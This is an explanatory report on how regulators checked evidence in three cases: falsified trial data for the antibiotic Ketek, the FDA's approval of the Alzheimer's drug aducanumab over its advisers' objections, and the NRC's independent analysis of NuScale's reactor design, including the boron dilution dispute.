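| Trovafloxacin (withdrawn from sale in the 1990s) | 58 |

That same month, John Jenkins, a senior FDA official, had told *The Wall Street Journal* that Ketek's liver problems looked "not all that different" from those of similar antibiotics. Reporting rates are rough, because doctors may report more problems with a new drug or one in the news. Ross accepted this but argued that differences of more than threefold are generally real.

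The same office counted 35 serious liver injuries in 5.3 million uses, or about one in 150,000. Ross cited a study in which only one in 16 liver injuries was reported to the authorities. He assumed that doctors were twice as likely to report serious ones, which would mean eight actual cases for each report and a true rate of about one in 20,000.

Even without false data, Study 3014 might have missed a risk of one serious liver injury per 20,000 patients. About half of its 24,000 patients took Ketek, and at that rate the chance of seeing no such injuries among 12,000 patients is (1 − 1/20,000)^12,000, or about 55%. The trial might still have picked up milder liver problems that pointed to the danger, but only if doctors followed their patients and reported what they found.

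The acceptable level of risk also depended on how much the drug helped patients. John Powers, another former FDA scientist, testified that 12 of 17 placebo-controlled studies of antibiotics for sinus infections had found no evidence of benefit, as had 9 of 14 for bronchial infections. Ketek's trials had compared it only with older antibiotics. If an older drug does nothing for a mild infection that clears up by itself, a new drug can match its results without having any benefit.

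In December 2006 a new advisory committee recommended keeping Ketek for pneumonia only. On 12 February 2007, the day before the first House hearing, the FDA withdrew its approval for sinusitis and bronchitis and added a boxed warning, the most prominent warning on a US drug label. Ross wanted the agency to suspend sales until it had resolved the doubts about the data. At that hearing, Stupak said about ten deaths were related to the drug.

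### What the FDA can do about false data

The FDA publishes warning letters that list a recipient's violations, and it usually gives the recipient 15 working days to explain how it will correct them. A warning letter carries no penalty, though it can lead to one. In October 2007, more than five years after Study 3014 ended, the FDA sent Sanofi-Aventis a warning letter about its monitoring of the trial.

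The FDA can disqualify a doctor who repeatedly or deliberately breaks the rules or submits false information, which stops the doctor from receiving experimental drugs. It sends a notice, considers the doctor's explanation and offers a hearing before it decides. Debarment is a separate penalty that usually follows a criminal conviction and bars a person from working for drug companies on products that need FDA approval. Congressional staff found that the FDA took an average of 38 months after a conviction to begin debarment. In February 2008 it had still not debarred Kirkman-Campbell, who was in prison.

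Kirkman-Campbell's patients made up less than 2% of Study 3014, so reviewers could easily have rerun the analysis without them. But the FDA had found problems at every site it inspected, so it had no sound basis for trusting the rest of the data.

The FDA adopted its Application Integrity Policy in 1991, after some makers of generic drugs bribed its staff and submitted false data. The policy applies when the agency finds a pattern of false statements or similar misconduct that puts a firm's data in doubt. The FDA then stops reviewing the affected applications. The firm must identify the people responsible, have its data audited and submit a plan to correct the problems. The FDA inspects again before it resumes its reviews. The policy can hold up many products at once, as it did for the Indian manufacturer Ranbaxy, so a firm has much more to lose than from the exclusion of one site.

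**Prosecution.** Under the general law on false statements, prosecutors must prove that the company knew the data were false when it submitted them. Loveland believed Aventis should have known, but didn't think he could prove beyond reasonable doubt that it did. He took his evidence to federal prosecutors in June 2007, about a month before the five-year time limit expired. They declined the case, writing that a conviction was highly unlikely because the FDA had not relied on the study and had approved Ketek anyway. The FDA's defence of its approval, that it had not relied on the study, thus helped to protect the company. Loveland told Congress that he would have pursued a lesser charge that didn't require proof of knowledge, but the law provided one only for false reports about medical devices.

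### When one laboratory tests for many companies

False data can spread further when many companies use the same contractor. Generic drugs need absorption studies, called bioequivalence studies, in which volunteers take both the generic and the original, and a laboratory measures the drug in their blood over several hours. Many generic manufacturers pay contract laboratories to do this.

In September 2021 the FDA announced that it would no longer accept studies from Synchron Research Services, a contract laboratory in Ahmedabad, India. Companies that had used its studies had to repeat them elsewhere, including for drugs already on sale. The FDA had inspected the laboratory and analysed data from several companies' applications together, which no manufacturer could do because each saw only its own studies. The FDA found that blood results from different volunteers were implausibly alike, much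 as PPD had found in Alabama.

### How often inspections delay approval

FDA officials examined one year of applications to see how inspection findings related to the agency's decisions. About one application in 20 was delayed because inspections had cast doubt on its clinical data, according to FDAnews' *Data Integrity Issues in Clinical Trials Lead to Approval Delays* (2016). The faults most likely to cause a delay included checking data entry poorly, enrolling ineligible patients, and changing a database after the company had closed it and learned who received which drug.

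The study also found that inspection findings correlated strongly with decisions to delay or refuse approval. Some correlation is unsurprising, because the inspection office advises reviewers on whether they can rely on the data. The one-in-20 figure includes only problems that inspectors found, so the share of applications with unreliable data could be higher.

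## Aducanumab: approval over the objections of expert advisers

In the Ketek case, FDA managers kept their doubts about a trial from the outside experts who voted on the drug. With aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm, the experts read the doubts, agreed with them, and voted against the drug in November 2020. The FDA still approved it seven months later. This time the dispute was about how to analyse genuine data and what they showed.

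### What advisory committees do

An advisory committee questions the evidence for a drug in public and gives the FDA advice that the agency doesn't have to follow. The FDA appoints the members, who are mostly scientific experts from outside the government. Some committees also include patient or consumer representatives and a nonvoting industry representative. Before a meeting, the members receive briefing documents, normally one from the company and one from the FDA's reviewers. Both sides then present their views, and the members usually vote on questions that the FDA has written.

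The FDA usually follows its committees' advice, as Oakes (2020) notes in *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*. *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2025) is a review of 24 approvals by the inspector general of the FDA's parent department. The FDA had convened a committee for ten of the 24, and in three of those ten the committee had not supported approval. These figures can't show how often the FDA overrules its advisers, because the sample contains only drugs it approved. The inspector general also chose ten of the 24 because people had already raised concerns about them.

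### Two identical trials with different results

In Alzheimer's disease, a protein called amyloid beta builds up in the brain in clumps known as plaques. Aducanumab is an antibody that removes them. In 2015 Biogen began two identical trials, ENGAGE and EMERGE, which together enrolled 3,285 patients in the early stages of the disease. Patients received a high dose, a low dose or a placebo. After 78 weeks, doctors scored their memory and everyday functioning on an 18-point scale called the CDR-SB, on which higher scores are worse.

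In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials for futility, after an independent committee analysed the interim results and found the trials unlikely to succeed. Once data that came in after that analysis were included, EMERGE was positive. Its placebo patients had worsened by 1.74 points on average and those on the high dose by 0.39 points less, so the drug appeared to slow decline by 22%. If the drug did nothing, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 1.2% of the time.

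In ENGAGE, high-dose patients did about 2% worse than those on placebo, according to FDA slides quoted by the National Center for Health Research (NCHR). The two trials were almost the same size, so a simple average of their results puts the slowing at about 10%. Even in EMERGE, it was unclear how much a 0.39-point difference would help patients live independently or recognise family members, as the Associated Press reported in *FDA panel reviews 1st new Alzheimer's drug in 2 decades* (2020).

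The early stop had also left almost half of EMERGE's patients without a 78-week score. Biogen and the FDA used statistical estimates in place of the missing scores.

### Why the results might have differed

Biogen attributed the trials' different results to the dose. About two-thirds of the patients carried a gene variant called APOE4, which makes the drug's main side effect, swelling or bleeding in the brain, more likely. Biogen had limited carriers to 6 milligrams per kilogram, then raised the limit to 10 partway through. ENGAGE had started a month before EMERGE, and its patients received fewer doses at the higher level. *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* reports Biogen's claim that the ENGAGE patients who received the most of the drug did about as well as those in EMERGE.

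The explanation is plausible, but Biogen arrived at it after seeing the results. Biogen also gave up the protection of random assignment, because patients who manage to take the most doses may differ from the rest in ways that affect how fast they decline. Tristan Massie, the FDA statistician who reviewed the trials, noticed that treated patients without APOE4 did no better than patients on placebo in EMERGE. These patients could receive the full dose from the start, so they should have benefited if dose was what mattered.

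Massie thought that EMERGE's good result might be due to chance in its placebo group. If the higher dose had made the difference, high-dose patients should have declined more slowly once Biogen introduced it. He found that they declined at about the same rate as before, while the average decline in the placebo group rose from 1.51 points to 1.75.

Dickson, Hennessey and colleagues (2023), in *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space*, reject this argument. They work at Pentara Corporation and reanalysed the dispute using published summaries. They note that Biogen had designed the trials expecting placebo patients to worsen by 2.0 points, so 1.74 was not unusually steep. The placebo group still matters a good deal to the size of the effect. ENGAGE's placebo patients worsened by 1.56 points, and if EMERGE's had done the same, the effect would have been 0.21 points instead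 of 0.39. But each trial has its own placebo group so that treated patients can be compared with others in the same trial, and the 1.2% figure already allows for chance differences in who is assigned to placebo. Massie also spotted his pattern after the results were in, a weakness shared by Biogen's dose theory.

Massie's other main objection was that many patients could tell they were on the drug. About a third of the high-dose group had the brain side effect, and their doctors had to pause treatment and order extra scans, which revealed to the patients and some of the doctors that they were getting the drug rather than the placebo. CDR-SB scores depend partly on what patients and their carers report, and people who know they are getting a promising drug may report better results. The apparent benefit was also confined to APOE4 carriers, the patients most prone to the side effect. Biogen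 replied that its result remained when it excluded scores recorded after a side effect. Massie answered that this doesn't solve the problem, because excluding those scores leaves the treatment and placebo groups unbalanced.

Massie's argument about three further measures of memory and daily functioning was weaker. He argued that the results could not count as significant because the low dose had failed on the main measure. Dickson and colleagues reply that the analysis plan, which the FDA had accepted in advance, allowed testing of the high dose to continue anyway. On that reading, the high dose succeeded on all three. They also criticize the FDA's clinical reviewers for accepting Biogen's explanation and concluding that ENGAGE did not detract from EMERGE. They think much of the difference between the trials remains unexplained.

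### The votes

The committee met on 6 November 2020, with 11 voting members. The questions below are shortened from FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020).

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does EMERGE, viewed without regard for ENGAGE, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does an earlier, smaller trial provide supporting evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the underlying biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
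| In light of all the analyses, is it reasonable to treat EMERGE as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The earlier trial had 165 patients, and Biogen had not designed it to detect a clinical benefit.

Several members objected to the first question. Michael Gold, the industry representative, said he had serious problems with separating two trials of identical design. The FDA had also put its favourable clinical review on the programme but left out Massie's critical one. The members had read Massie's review in their background papers, and at least three thanked him by name. Oakes reports that Scott Emerson, a biostatistician on the committee, called the presentations "terrifically one-sided".

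### Approval on a surrogate endpoint

The FDA kept considering Aduhelm for ordinary approval until April 2021. On 7 April, an internal council of FDA experts also gave an unfavourable opinion. Three weeks later, the agency told Biogen that it was considering accelerated approval instead.

Ordinary approval requires evidence that a drug improves how patients feel, function or survive. Since 1992, the FDA has also offered accelerated approval for serious diseases, especially those without a satisfactory treatment. Under this path, a company can instead show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a marker that stands in for the benefit. For some cancers the marker is tumour shrinkage, which doctors can measure long before they know whether patients live longer. The effect must be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, a phrase that neither the law nor the FDA defines precisely. The company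 can sell the drug while it runs a required confirmatory trial to find out whether the benefit exists.

For Aduhelm, the surrogate was the removal of amyloid plaque, and the FDA approved the drug on that basis on 7 June 2021. Billy Dunn, who headed the FDA's neuroscience office, explained the decision to the committee's chairman in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* (2021). He wrote that the evidence of plaque removal was substantial, and that accelerated approval existed for cases where the final benefit was still uncertain.

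The committee had largely accepted that the drug removed plaque, but its members doubted whether removing plaque helped patients, according to Alzforum's *FDA Advisory Committee Throws Cold Water on Aducanumab Filing*. In Biogen's trials, dose groups that lost more plaque generally declined more slowly, but the high-dose group in ENGAGE lost plaque without any slowing of decline. This is the kind of result one would worry about when plaque loss is used as a surrogate for clinical benefit.

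The FDA never asked the committee about accelerated approval. Dunn had told the members in November that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate. The FDA had also written, in 2018 guidance that was still in force, that there was "no sufficiently reliable evidence" for using such markers to predict a benefit in early Alzheimer's. The head of the agency's statistics office opposed any kind of approval.

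### A reviewer that helped to build the case

*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report from the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, describes how closely the FDA worked with Biogen. In May 2019, two months after the trials stopped, Dunn discussed the data with Biogen's head of research at a conference and suggested a formal meeting. At that meeting in June, the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyse the data together in a working group. Over the next year, Dunn attended at least 45 of the group's meetings. FDA statisticians took part at first, but after they raised concerns, the organisers stopped inviting them in about October 2019.

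The House staff and the inspector general give very different counts of the contacts, because they counted different things.

| | House committees' staff | HHS OIG |
|---|---|---|
| What they counted | Meetings, calls and substantive emails, using records from both the FDA and Biogen | Meetings in the FDA's administrative file, its official record of the approval |
| July 2019 to July 2020 | At least 115 contacts, including 52 working-group meetings | 5 meetings |
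| Whole file | Not counted | 13 meetings |
| Contacts without a proper record | 66 calls and email exchanges, and at least 4 meetings | 4 meetings mentioned without minutes or a summary |

The items House staff list add up to 118, though they give 115 as a minimum. The inspector general's appendix lists eight meetings for aducanumab, while the main text gives 13, with no explanation. Neither discrepancy matters much. The FDA's file recorded five meetings in a year when there were around 50. The FDA could not say how many contacts there had been in total, and it had relied on Biogen to keep the working group's records.

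The FDA and Biogen also wrote the committee's briefing document together. The agency had done this only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. Its cancer office told investigators that it would have hesitated to do so when FDA reviewers disagreed. Biogen saw drafts of the FDA's responses to its arguments, and the FDA once asked Biogen to move one of the agency's paragraphs into the company's section. The statisticians learned of the document when they received a draft, two or three days before their comments were due.

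The worry about objectivity is stronger here than when the FDA advises a company on designing a trial, because advice given beforehand can't favour a result that nobody has seen. The FDA officials in the working group already knew which trial looked good when they helped choose analyses of the failed programme, and some of them would later judge the application. Public Citizen (2020), a consumer group, complained that the collaboration had compromised the reviewers' independence, which prompted the FDA to investigate itself.

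The FDA's internal review concluded in May 2021 that the working group was unusual but appropriate, given the need for a treatment, and that the joint briefing document was inappropriate. Dunn had thought that EMERGE might be "a home run", but the House staff replied that the FDA had agreed to the working group before anyone had done the analyses needed to know that. Alzforum reported that Biogen said it stood by the integrity of its actions.

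### The case for approving it

More than six million Americans had Alzheimer's, and the FDA had approved no new treatment since 2003. If the drug worked, early-stage patients would have lost time they could not get back during several more years of trials. The officials who backed accelerated approval included the heads of the FDA's drug, biologics and cancer centres, so the decision did not rest on the working group alone. Some reviewers even favoured ordinary approval.

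The FDA's reviewers also cited some newer evidence from two other antibodies that remove amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, in documents described in Citeline's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong*. Early trials of both had linked plaque removal to slower decline, and some of those data had not been available to the committee in November. Later events partly supported the agency. Lecanemab received accelerated approval in January 2023 and ordinary approval later that year, after a confirmatory trial showed a benefit. Donanemab won ordinary approval in 2024. But gantenerumab, another antibody aimed at amyloid, failed in two trials in 2022.

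The successes make it more believable that removing plaque can help, but they don't show that aducanumab helped anyone, since antibodies can differ in how much plaque they remove, how quickly, and with what side effects. They do show that companies could complete convincing trials in this disease, which is what most of the committee wanted from Biogen. Massie had warned that approving a doubtful drug could make it harder to recruit patients for trials of better ones, according to NeurologyLive's *Aducanumab Approval Not Recommended by FDA Advisory Committee*. An unmet need is therefore a reason to approve a drug early only if the approval doesn't make it harder to find one that works.

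### Resignations and withdrawal from sale

Three committee members resigned within days of the approval. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". The FDA had approved Aduhelm for Alzheimer's disease in general, although the trials had tested it only in patients in the early stages. A month later, at Biogen's request, the agency revised the label to say that treatment should begin in those stages.

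Biogen had set the price of Aduhelm at $56,000 a year and expected Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, to cover more than 85% of the intended patients. Several hospitals and insurers declined to offer or pay for the drug. Biogen halved the price, but its 2021 revenue from the drug was only $3 million. In April 2022 Medicare restricted coverage to patients in approved studies, and Biogen dismantled most of its sales operation the next month.

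Biogen withdrew aducanumab in January 2024, according to Healthcare Brew (2025), and ended the confirmatory trial, which the FDA had given it until August 2029 to finish. As a result, nobody knows whether the drug slows Alzheimer's disease.

### Other accelerated approvals and the new rules

The inspector general reviewed 24 accelerated approvals to see whether the FDA had handled others in the same way, and found similar concerns with three, including aducanumab. The second was eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease, which the head of the drug centre approved in 2016 despite the review team's objections and a committee vote of 8 to 6 against it. The third was a drug to prevent premature birth, which the FDA's reviewers accepted in 2011 only after three rounds of review. Its confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but the FDA did not remove it from the market until 2023.

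Three in 24 can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, because all three drugs were among the ten that the inspector general picked for existing concerns. The 14 picked at random raised no concerns, which is only mildly reassuring. Even if one accelerated approval in ten had such problems, a random sample of 14 would include none of them about 23% of the time (0.9¹⁴). The inspector general also reviewed only procedure, not whether any of the approvals was right.

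A questionable approval can also lower the standard for later drugs. After approving eteplirsen, the FDA approved three more drugs for the same muscle disease using the same surrogate endpoint. One reviewer doubted that the effect was large enough but felt bound by the earlier decisions.

In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before granting accelerated approval, and gave it a faster way to withdraw drugs that fail. The law addresses a real weakness, since the inspector general had found that more than a third of the approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials had trials past their planned completion dates. It also created a council of senior FDA officials to make accelerated approvals more consistent.

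The inspector general recommended that the FDA define when this council must advise on a drug, for instance when reviewers disagree, when an advisory committee has serious concerns, or when the company relies on analyses outside its original plan. Aducanumab would have met all three conditions. The FDA refused, arguing that this would waste senior officials' time and could disqualify them from hearing a company's appeal later. It did agree to a second recommendation, to keep better records of its meetings with companies. According to HHS OIG's summary, the inspector general closed both recommendations in May 2026, listing the one on records as implemented and the one on the council as not implemented.

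The FDA still does not have to consult outside committees, and the inspector general's sample suggests that it began consulting them less often on accelerated approvals. It took nine of the 14 sampled approvals up to 2016 to a committee, but only one of the ten between 2017 and 2022, which was aducanumab.

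## NuScale: checking a reactor design with the regulator's own computer codes

The FDA can reanalyse a drug company's data, but it can't rerun the trial. The NRC is in a slightly better position because much of the evidence for a new reactor design comes from computer simulations, and the NRC has its own simulation programs (codes). Companies rely on simulations because they can't deliberately break a pipe in a working reactor to study the accident. NRC staff can model the applicant's reactor, simulate the same accident and check whether they get the same result. The agency calls this confirmatory analysis.

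NuScale Power, an Oregon company, applied in December 2016 for certification of a small reactor that cools itself without pumps. Certification approves a design independently of any particular site. World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review* (2020) described NuScale's as the first small modular reactor to go through the process. During the review, calculations by the regulator's staff contradicted the company's for at least one accident scenario. But an advisory committee, not a computer code, drew attention to the most serious problem.

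### What a safety analysis has to show

A designer lists the accidents that the reactor must withstand, simulates each one and compares the results with fixed limits. NRC's *Transient and Accident Analyses*, a chapter of the staff's final evaluation of NuScale, sorts the accidents into seven categories. They include losing coolant, removing too much or too little heat, and faults that raise the core's power. Analysts make pessimistic assumptions, for example that a piece of safety equipment fails, or that the most effective control rod sticks outside the core. (Control rods absorb neutrons, which stops the nuclear chain reaction.)

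In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and water escapes. The fuel keeps producing heat from radioactive decay after the chain reaction stops. Without enough water, the metal tubes that hold the fuel, called cladding, can overheat and react with steam to produce hydrogen. NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a draft evaluation of the method NuScale uses for a later version of its reactor, lists the five limits that the federal rule 10 CFR 50.46 sets for this accident.

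| What the applicant calculates | Limit |
|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | 2,200°F (1,204°C) |
| Cladding oxidation | 17% of the original thickness at any point |
| Hydrogen produced | 1% of the amount that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted |
| Shape of the core | Water can still cool it |
| Long-term cooling | The core stays acceptably cool for as long as decay heat lasts |

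NuScale set itself the stricter target of keeping the fuel covered with water throughout every loss-of-coolant accident the design has to withstand, so that the cladding never heats up. Its method therefore leaves out the equations for how cladding swells, bursts and oxidises. If a calculation showed the water dropping below the top of the fuel, the method would no longer apply, and NuScale would have to submit a new one for review.

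### Reviewing the method

NuScale submitted its methods in topical reports, which applicants use to seek NRC approval of a calculation method before relying on it in a licensing case. NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report by Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* covers the method for accidents other than loss of coolant. NuScale included sample results in its topical report on that method but didn't ask the NRC to approve them. Approving the method separately is a little like settling the analysis plan for a drug trial in advance, but it offers less protection because NuScale could see its own results throughout and revised both the method and the design during the review.

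The method starts with a table in which specialists list the physical effects that might matter in an accident and rank them by importance. High-ranked effects get the most careful modelling and testing. If the specialists overlook an effect, it may not be modelled or tested.

The staff then audited the calculations behind the method. NRC's *Audit Summary for the Regulatory Audit of NuScale Topical Report TR-0516-49416-P* describes eight months of work ending in January 2018. The 18-person team, a third of them from an outside contractor, mostly read documents in NuScale's electronic reading room and discussed them by telephone. They also visited the company's Maryland office a few times. NuScale told them it had found an error in one of its sample calculations, and the staff asked for the corrected results.

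When the staff want to base a decision on something they read in an audit, they send the applicant a request for additional information, because reading a document in an audit does not put it on the official record. The applicant must answer in writing. This audit led to 15 questions in five requests.

Several of the questions were about how NuScale had tested its code against experiments. In its guidance, the NRC asks for two kinds of test. One isolates a single effect, such as steam condensing in a tube, and the other reproduces the interactions in a whole reactor, usually on a smaller scale. NuScale used data from NIST-1, a scale model of its reactor, as well as from steam-generator tests at a facility called SIET and condensation experiments at KAIST, a Korean university. The auditors noticed that NuScale had adjusted some parameters to match the NIST-1 results without fully justifying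 the changes.

They also asked whether errors might be cancelling out. Suppose a model calculates the heat a steam generator removes by multiplying a coefficient by a temperature difference. If the coefficient is 25% too high and the temperature difference is 20% too low, the total is exactly right, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. The model will match the experiment but may be wrong about the full-size reactor, where the two errors might not cancel.

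### How independent is the second calculation?

The NRC's main code for coolant is TRACE, which calculates how water and steam move through a reactor and how hot they get. It uses MELCOR for severe accidents, in which the fuel melts and releases radioactive material. NuScale used NRELAP5, its own modification of an older code, RELAP5. The NRC built TRACE by combining several of its earlier codes, including RELAP5, so TRACE and NRELAP5 may share some assumptions about physics.

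The regulator's models also share inputs with NuScale's. The auditors built their confirmatory models from NuScale's drawings of the reactor and the test facilities, because no one else had the dimensions. A second code can catch a programming error or a badly chosen equation, but it is much less likely to catch a wrong drawing or selectively chosen data, such as the earthquake records behind the safety case for Japan's Hamaoka plant. It also checks only the design, so it couldn't have found the corrosion at Davis-Besse, an operating reactor in Ohio.

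Staff don't recalculate everything. They can ask the applicant to rerun its model with a harsher assumption, which takes less work and is often enough to show whether the assumption matters. They are also less likely to do their own calculation if the result has a large safety margin or the rules don't require analysis of that accident.

The regulator and the company can disagree about what belongs in that set. NuScale's emergency cooling relied on a new kind of blocking valve, and the staff wanted the accident analyses to assume that one might fail to close, but NuScale disagreed. In 2019 the NRC's commissioners told the staff to leave that failure out, citing the agency's policy of weighing how likely accidents are.

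### The boron question

In NuScale's reactor, water heats up in the core and rises through a chimney called the riser. It then spills over the top, cools against the steam generators and sinks back through an outer space called the downcomer. The reactor vessel stands inside a steel containment vessel in a large pool. In an accident, emergency valves open, and steam flows out of the reactor, condenses on the cold containment wall and returns as water. The original design had five of these valves, three at the top and two lower down. Cooling worked without pumps or electricity as long as at least one valve in each group opened.

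The water contains dissolved boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps keep the chain reaction from restarting. When the water boils, almost all of the boron stays behind in the core. The steam condenses into nearly boron-free water, and a large volume of it collects in the downcomer, right next to the core. If something pushes that water into the core quickly, the chain reaction could restart, possibly with enough force to damage the fuel.

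The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing panel of outside experts that Congress created, drew attention to this in early 2020. The NRC must refer reactor designs to this committee, which has to report on their safety, whereas the FDA can choose whether to consult a committee about a drug. The panel speaks officially only through published letters, according to the transcript of one of its meetings, NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, Nuscale Design-Centered Committee, Open Session* (2025).

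The committee had traditionally reviewed designs chapter by chapter. For the last part of the NuScale review, it also picked a few subjects that cut across chapters, including boron dilution, according to its NRC slides. That helped because the problem involved the core's physics, the cooling system, the accident simulations, the risk estimates and the operators' procedures, and a specialist who read the chapter on only one of these could have missed it.

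The staff had asked NuScale about boron in May 2018, and the company replied three times, the last in November 2019. In that last reply, NuScale focused on what happens after the emergency valves open and concluded that the core would keep at least its original concentration of boron for 72 hours. It did not adequately address the diluted water outside the core. In an internal report of 27 February 2020, NuScale attributed this shortcoming partly to its failure to carry out recommendations from its own ranking of physical effects.

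In May 2020 NuScale changed the design and explained the changes in a letter to the NRC (NuScale 2020). It added holes in the riser wall so that water containing boron could leak into the downcomer and mix with the water there. It also changed the signals that open the emergency valves so that the valves would open before much dilution had occurred.

### A leak with two answers

The holes work only while they are under water. NuScale calculated that in every leak the emergency valves would open before the water dropped below the holes. NRC staff disagreed with parts of that analysis and ran their own. An NRC supervisor's memo gives the results.

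| | NuScale | NRC staff |
|---|---|---|
| Do the holes stay under water until the valves open? | Yes, in every case | No, in one case |
| Conditions in the exception | None found | A very small (0.9%) break in a coolant discharge line, with the pool at 65°F instead of the usual 100°F and the valves at their least favourable tolerance |
| Does the reactor stay shut down? | Yes | Yes, if all the control rods go in |

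NuScale had also recognized that cold pools were a difficult case. It calculated that with very cold water the valves might get no early signal but would open by themselves within about 20 hours, while the holes would keep the downcomer safe for 24. It had offered the staff an analysis based on typical conditions and argued that operators would deal with a leak anyway. The staff found the exception because they insisted on assuming pessimistic conditions and no help from operators.

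The staff then accepted the design by dropping the usual assumption that one control rod sticks. The supervisor defended this because the exception required an unlikely combination of conditions and because NuScale was asking for an exemption from the relevant rule. That is reasonable, but the staff dropped the assumption only after learning that the design failed under it. Similarly, the FDA's statisticians are rightly suspicious when a drug company changes its analysis after seeing the results.

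NuScale thought the exercise was largely unnecessary. It estimated that operators would mishandle a leak about six times in ten million years of operation, and said that such a leak wouldn't damage the core. It thought the commissioners' 2019 decision on the blocking valve should have allowed the staff to settle the matter on the grounds that such a leak was very unlikely.

### A dissent inside the NRC

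The holes do not help once the emergency valves open, because the water then falls below them, and the downcomer can become dangerously dilute within a few hours. Operators would eventually want to refill the reactor, and on 3 June 2020 committee members asked whether doing so might push the diluted water into the core.

Shanlai Lu, an NRC reviewer, examined the question and concluded that the staff should not approve the design. In his dissent, *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events* (Lu, 2020), he estimated that if operators sprayed cold water in at the top, diluted water would fill the core in under a minute and add about 21 "dollars" of reactivity. One dollar is the point at which a chain reaction can grow in a fraction of a second. Lu called these results preliminary. Some of the staff's calculations for his report used NuScale's code and reactor model, so they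 were less independent than a TRACE run would have been.

Lu also asked what would happen if the operators did nothing. NuScale had assumed that water in the core mixed completely with the water above it. When Lu assumed that 95% of the boron-rich water returned to the core, the chain reaction restarted after about 9 hours with one rod stuck, and after about 20 hours with every rod in.

His supervisor rejected this. Experiments at VEERA, a Finnish test facility, had shown boron mixing well above the level where boiling begins. NuScale had also rerun its calculation with a less favourable assumption at the staff's request, and the reactor still stayed shut down in the new calculation. Lu had already argued, in effect, that VEERA was a poor stand-in for NuScale's reactor, because it had a 12-foot fuel bundle with about 10 centimetres of water on top, while NuScale had a 6-foot core under 10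 feet of water. The supervisor answered that NuScale had used the experiment only to show that boiling water mixes, so the difference in shape didn't matter. The public versions of both documents black out some of the mixing assumptions as trade secrets, so it is hard for an outsider to judge who was right.

Lu put the chance of core damage from refilling the reactor at between 1 in 3 million and 1 in 30,000 per year. He multiplied three numbers: how often the emergency valves would open (at least once in 1,000 years), the share of the fuel cycle with enough boron to cause trouble (a third), and the chance of an operator error (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100). Their product ranges from 1 in 3 million to 1 in 300,000, so the top of his range is ten times too high unless the valves open more often than his minimum. Even his highest figure meets the NRC's goal of less than 1 in 10,000 per year, but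 it would have seriously weakened the case for a design whose main attraction was its very low calculated risk.

The supervisor argued that refilling took several deliberate steps, so a mistake during refilling belonged in the overall risk assessment, not among the accidents the design must withstand. The NRC's research office had looked for ways a surge of water could damage the core. The worst one it identified required a pipe to break, the control rods and emergency valves to fail, and operators to inject water much faster than normal. The office also used temperatures from TRACE to check another possible surge, caused by steam bubbles collapsing in the riser, and found the effect trivial.

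Lu wanted NuScale to add a device that would release boron into the water without pumps or operators. The supervisor thought the device was unnecessary and said the NRC shouldn't dictate a particular fix when an applicant could meet the rules in several ways.

### What certification left open

In mid-2020 the committee wrote that it could not reach a final conclusion on safety until the boron problem was resolved. The staff's reply, *NuScale Area of Focus* (Nieh, 2020), only acknowledged this view. By 29 July the committee was satisfied enough to recommend certification. Its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020) found "reasonable assurance" that the reactor could be built and run without undue risk. But the committee wanted anyone applying to build one to show how operators could refill the reactor safely, and to include boron dilution in the risk assessment.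 The staff had thought it unnecessary to include boron dilution because they expected no core damage.

The NRC did not give "finality" to three other matters, meaning that it could reopen them when a company applied for a licence. They were the design of a shielding wall, possible leaks from the system for monitoring explosive gas after an accident, and the strength of the steam-generator tubes, which unstable water flow might wear out. Some committee members thought NuScale should have finished the work on the steam generators before certification.

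The members also disagreed about an exemption NuScale needed because its reactor could restart by itself if a control rod stayed stuck for a day or two. Most accepted the exemption because power would reach only about 2% and the event was unlikely, but all agreed that the exemption should not become a precedent.

José March-Leuba, who chaired the committee's accident-analysis group, was still uneasy that October. In *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module*, March-Leuba (2020) described three ways refilling might drive diluted water into the core, and he thought no one had fully analysed any of them. He accepted that this work could wait until a company had designed the rest of the plant, but said the NRC should not license a plant until the work was done. Independent calculations reassure outside experts much less when they can't examine them, and March-Leuba also complained that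 the staff had based their conclusions on two research-office papers without presenting them to the committee in detail.

### The larger version

The NRC approved a more powerful version of the reactor in May 2025. Each module produces 77 megawatts of electricity instead of 50. Its core has the same 37 fuel assemblies but produces 56% more heat.

NuScale also added baskets of boron oxide inside the containment vessel. After an accident, rails channel condensed steam through the baskets, where it dissolves boron before returning to the reactor. NuScale's slides about its original design had called an additional boron system "not required" (NuScale, 2020). The new system is much like the device Lu had asked for. Thomas Griffith, NuScale's licensing manager, told the committee in April 2025 that the company had listened to feedback on the first design and that the change made the reactor safer.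 In the company's analysis, the reactor no longer restarts by itself, so the new design doesn't need the exemption that had divided the committee.

NuScale tested how the boron dissolves and ran further tests on full prototypes of the emergency valves, which had been another of the committee's concerns in 2020. It also added equipment to control explosive gas. The staff still depended on NuScale for the dimensions of the boron system and the riser holes, which the company supplied through its electronic reading room.

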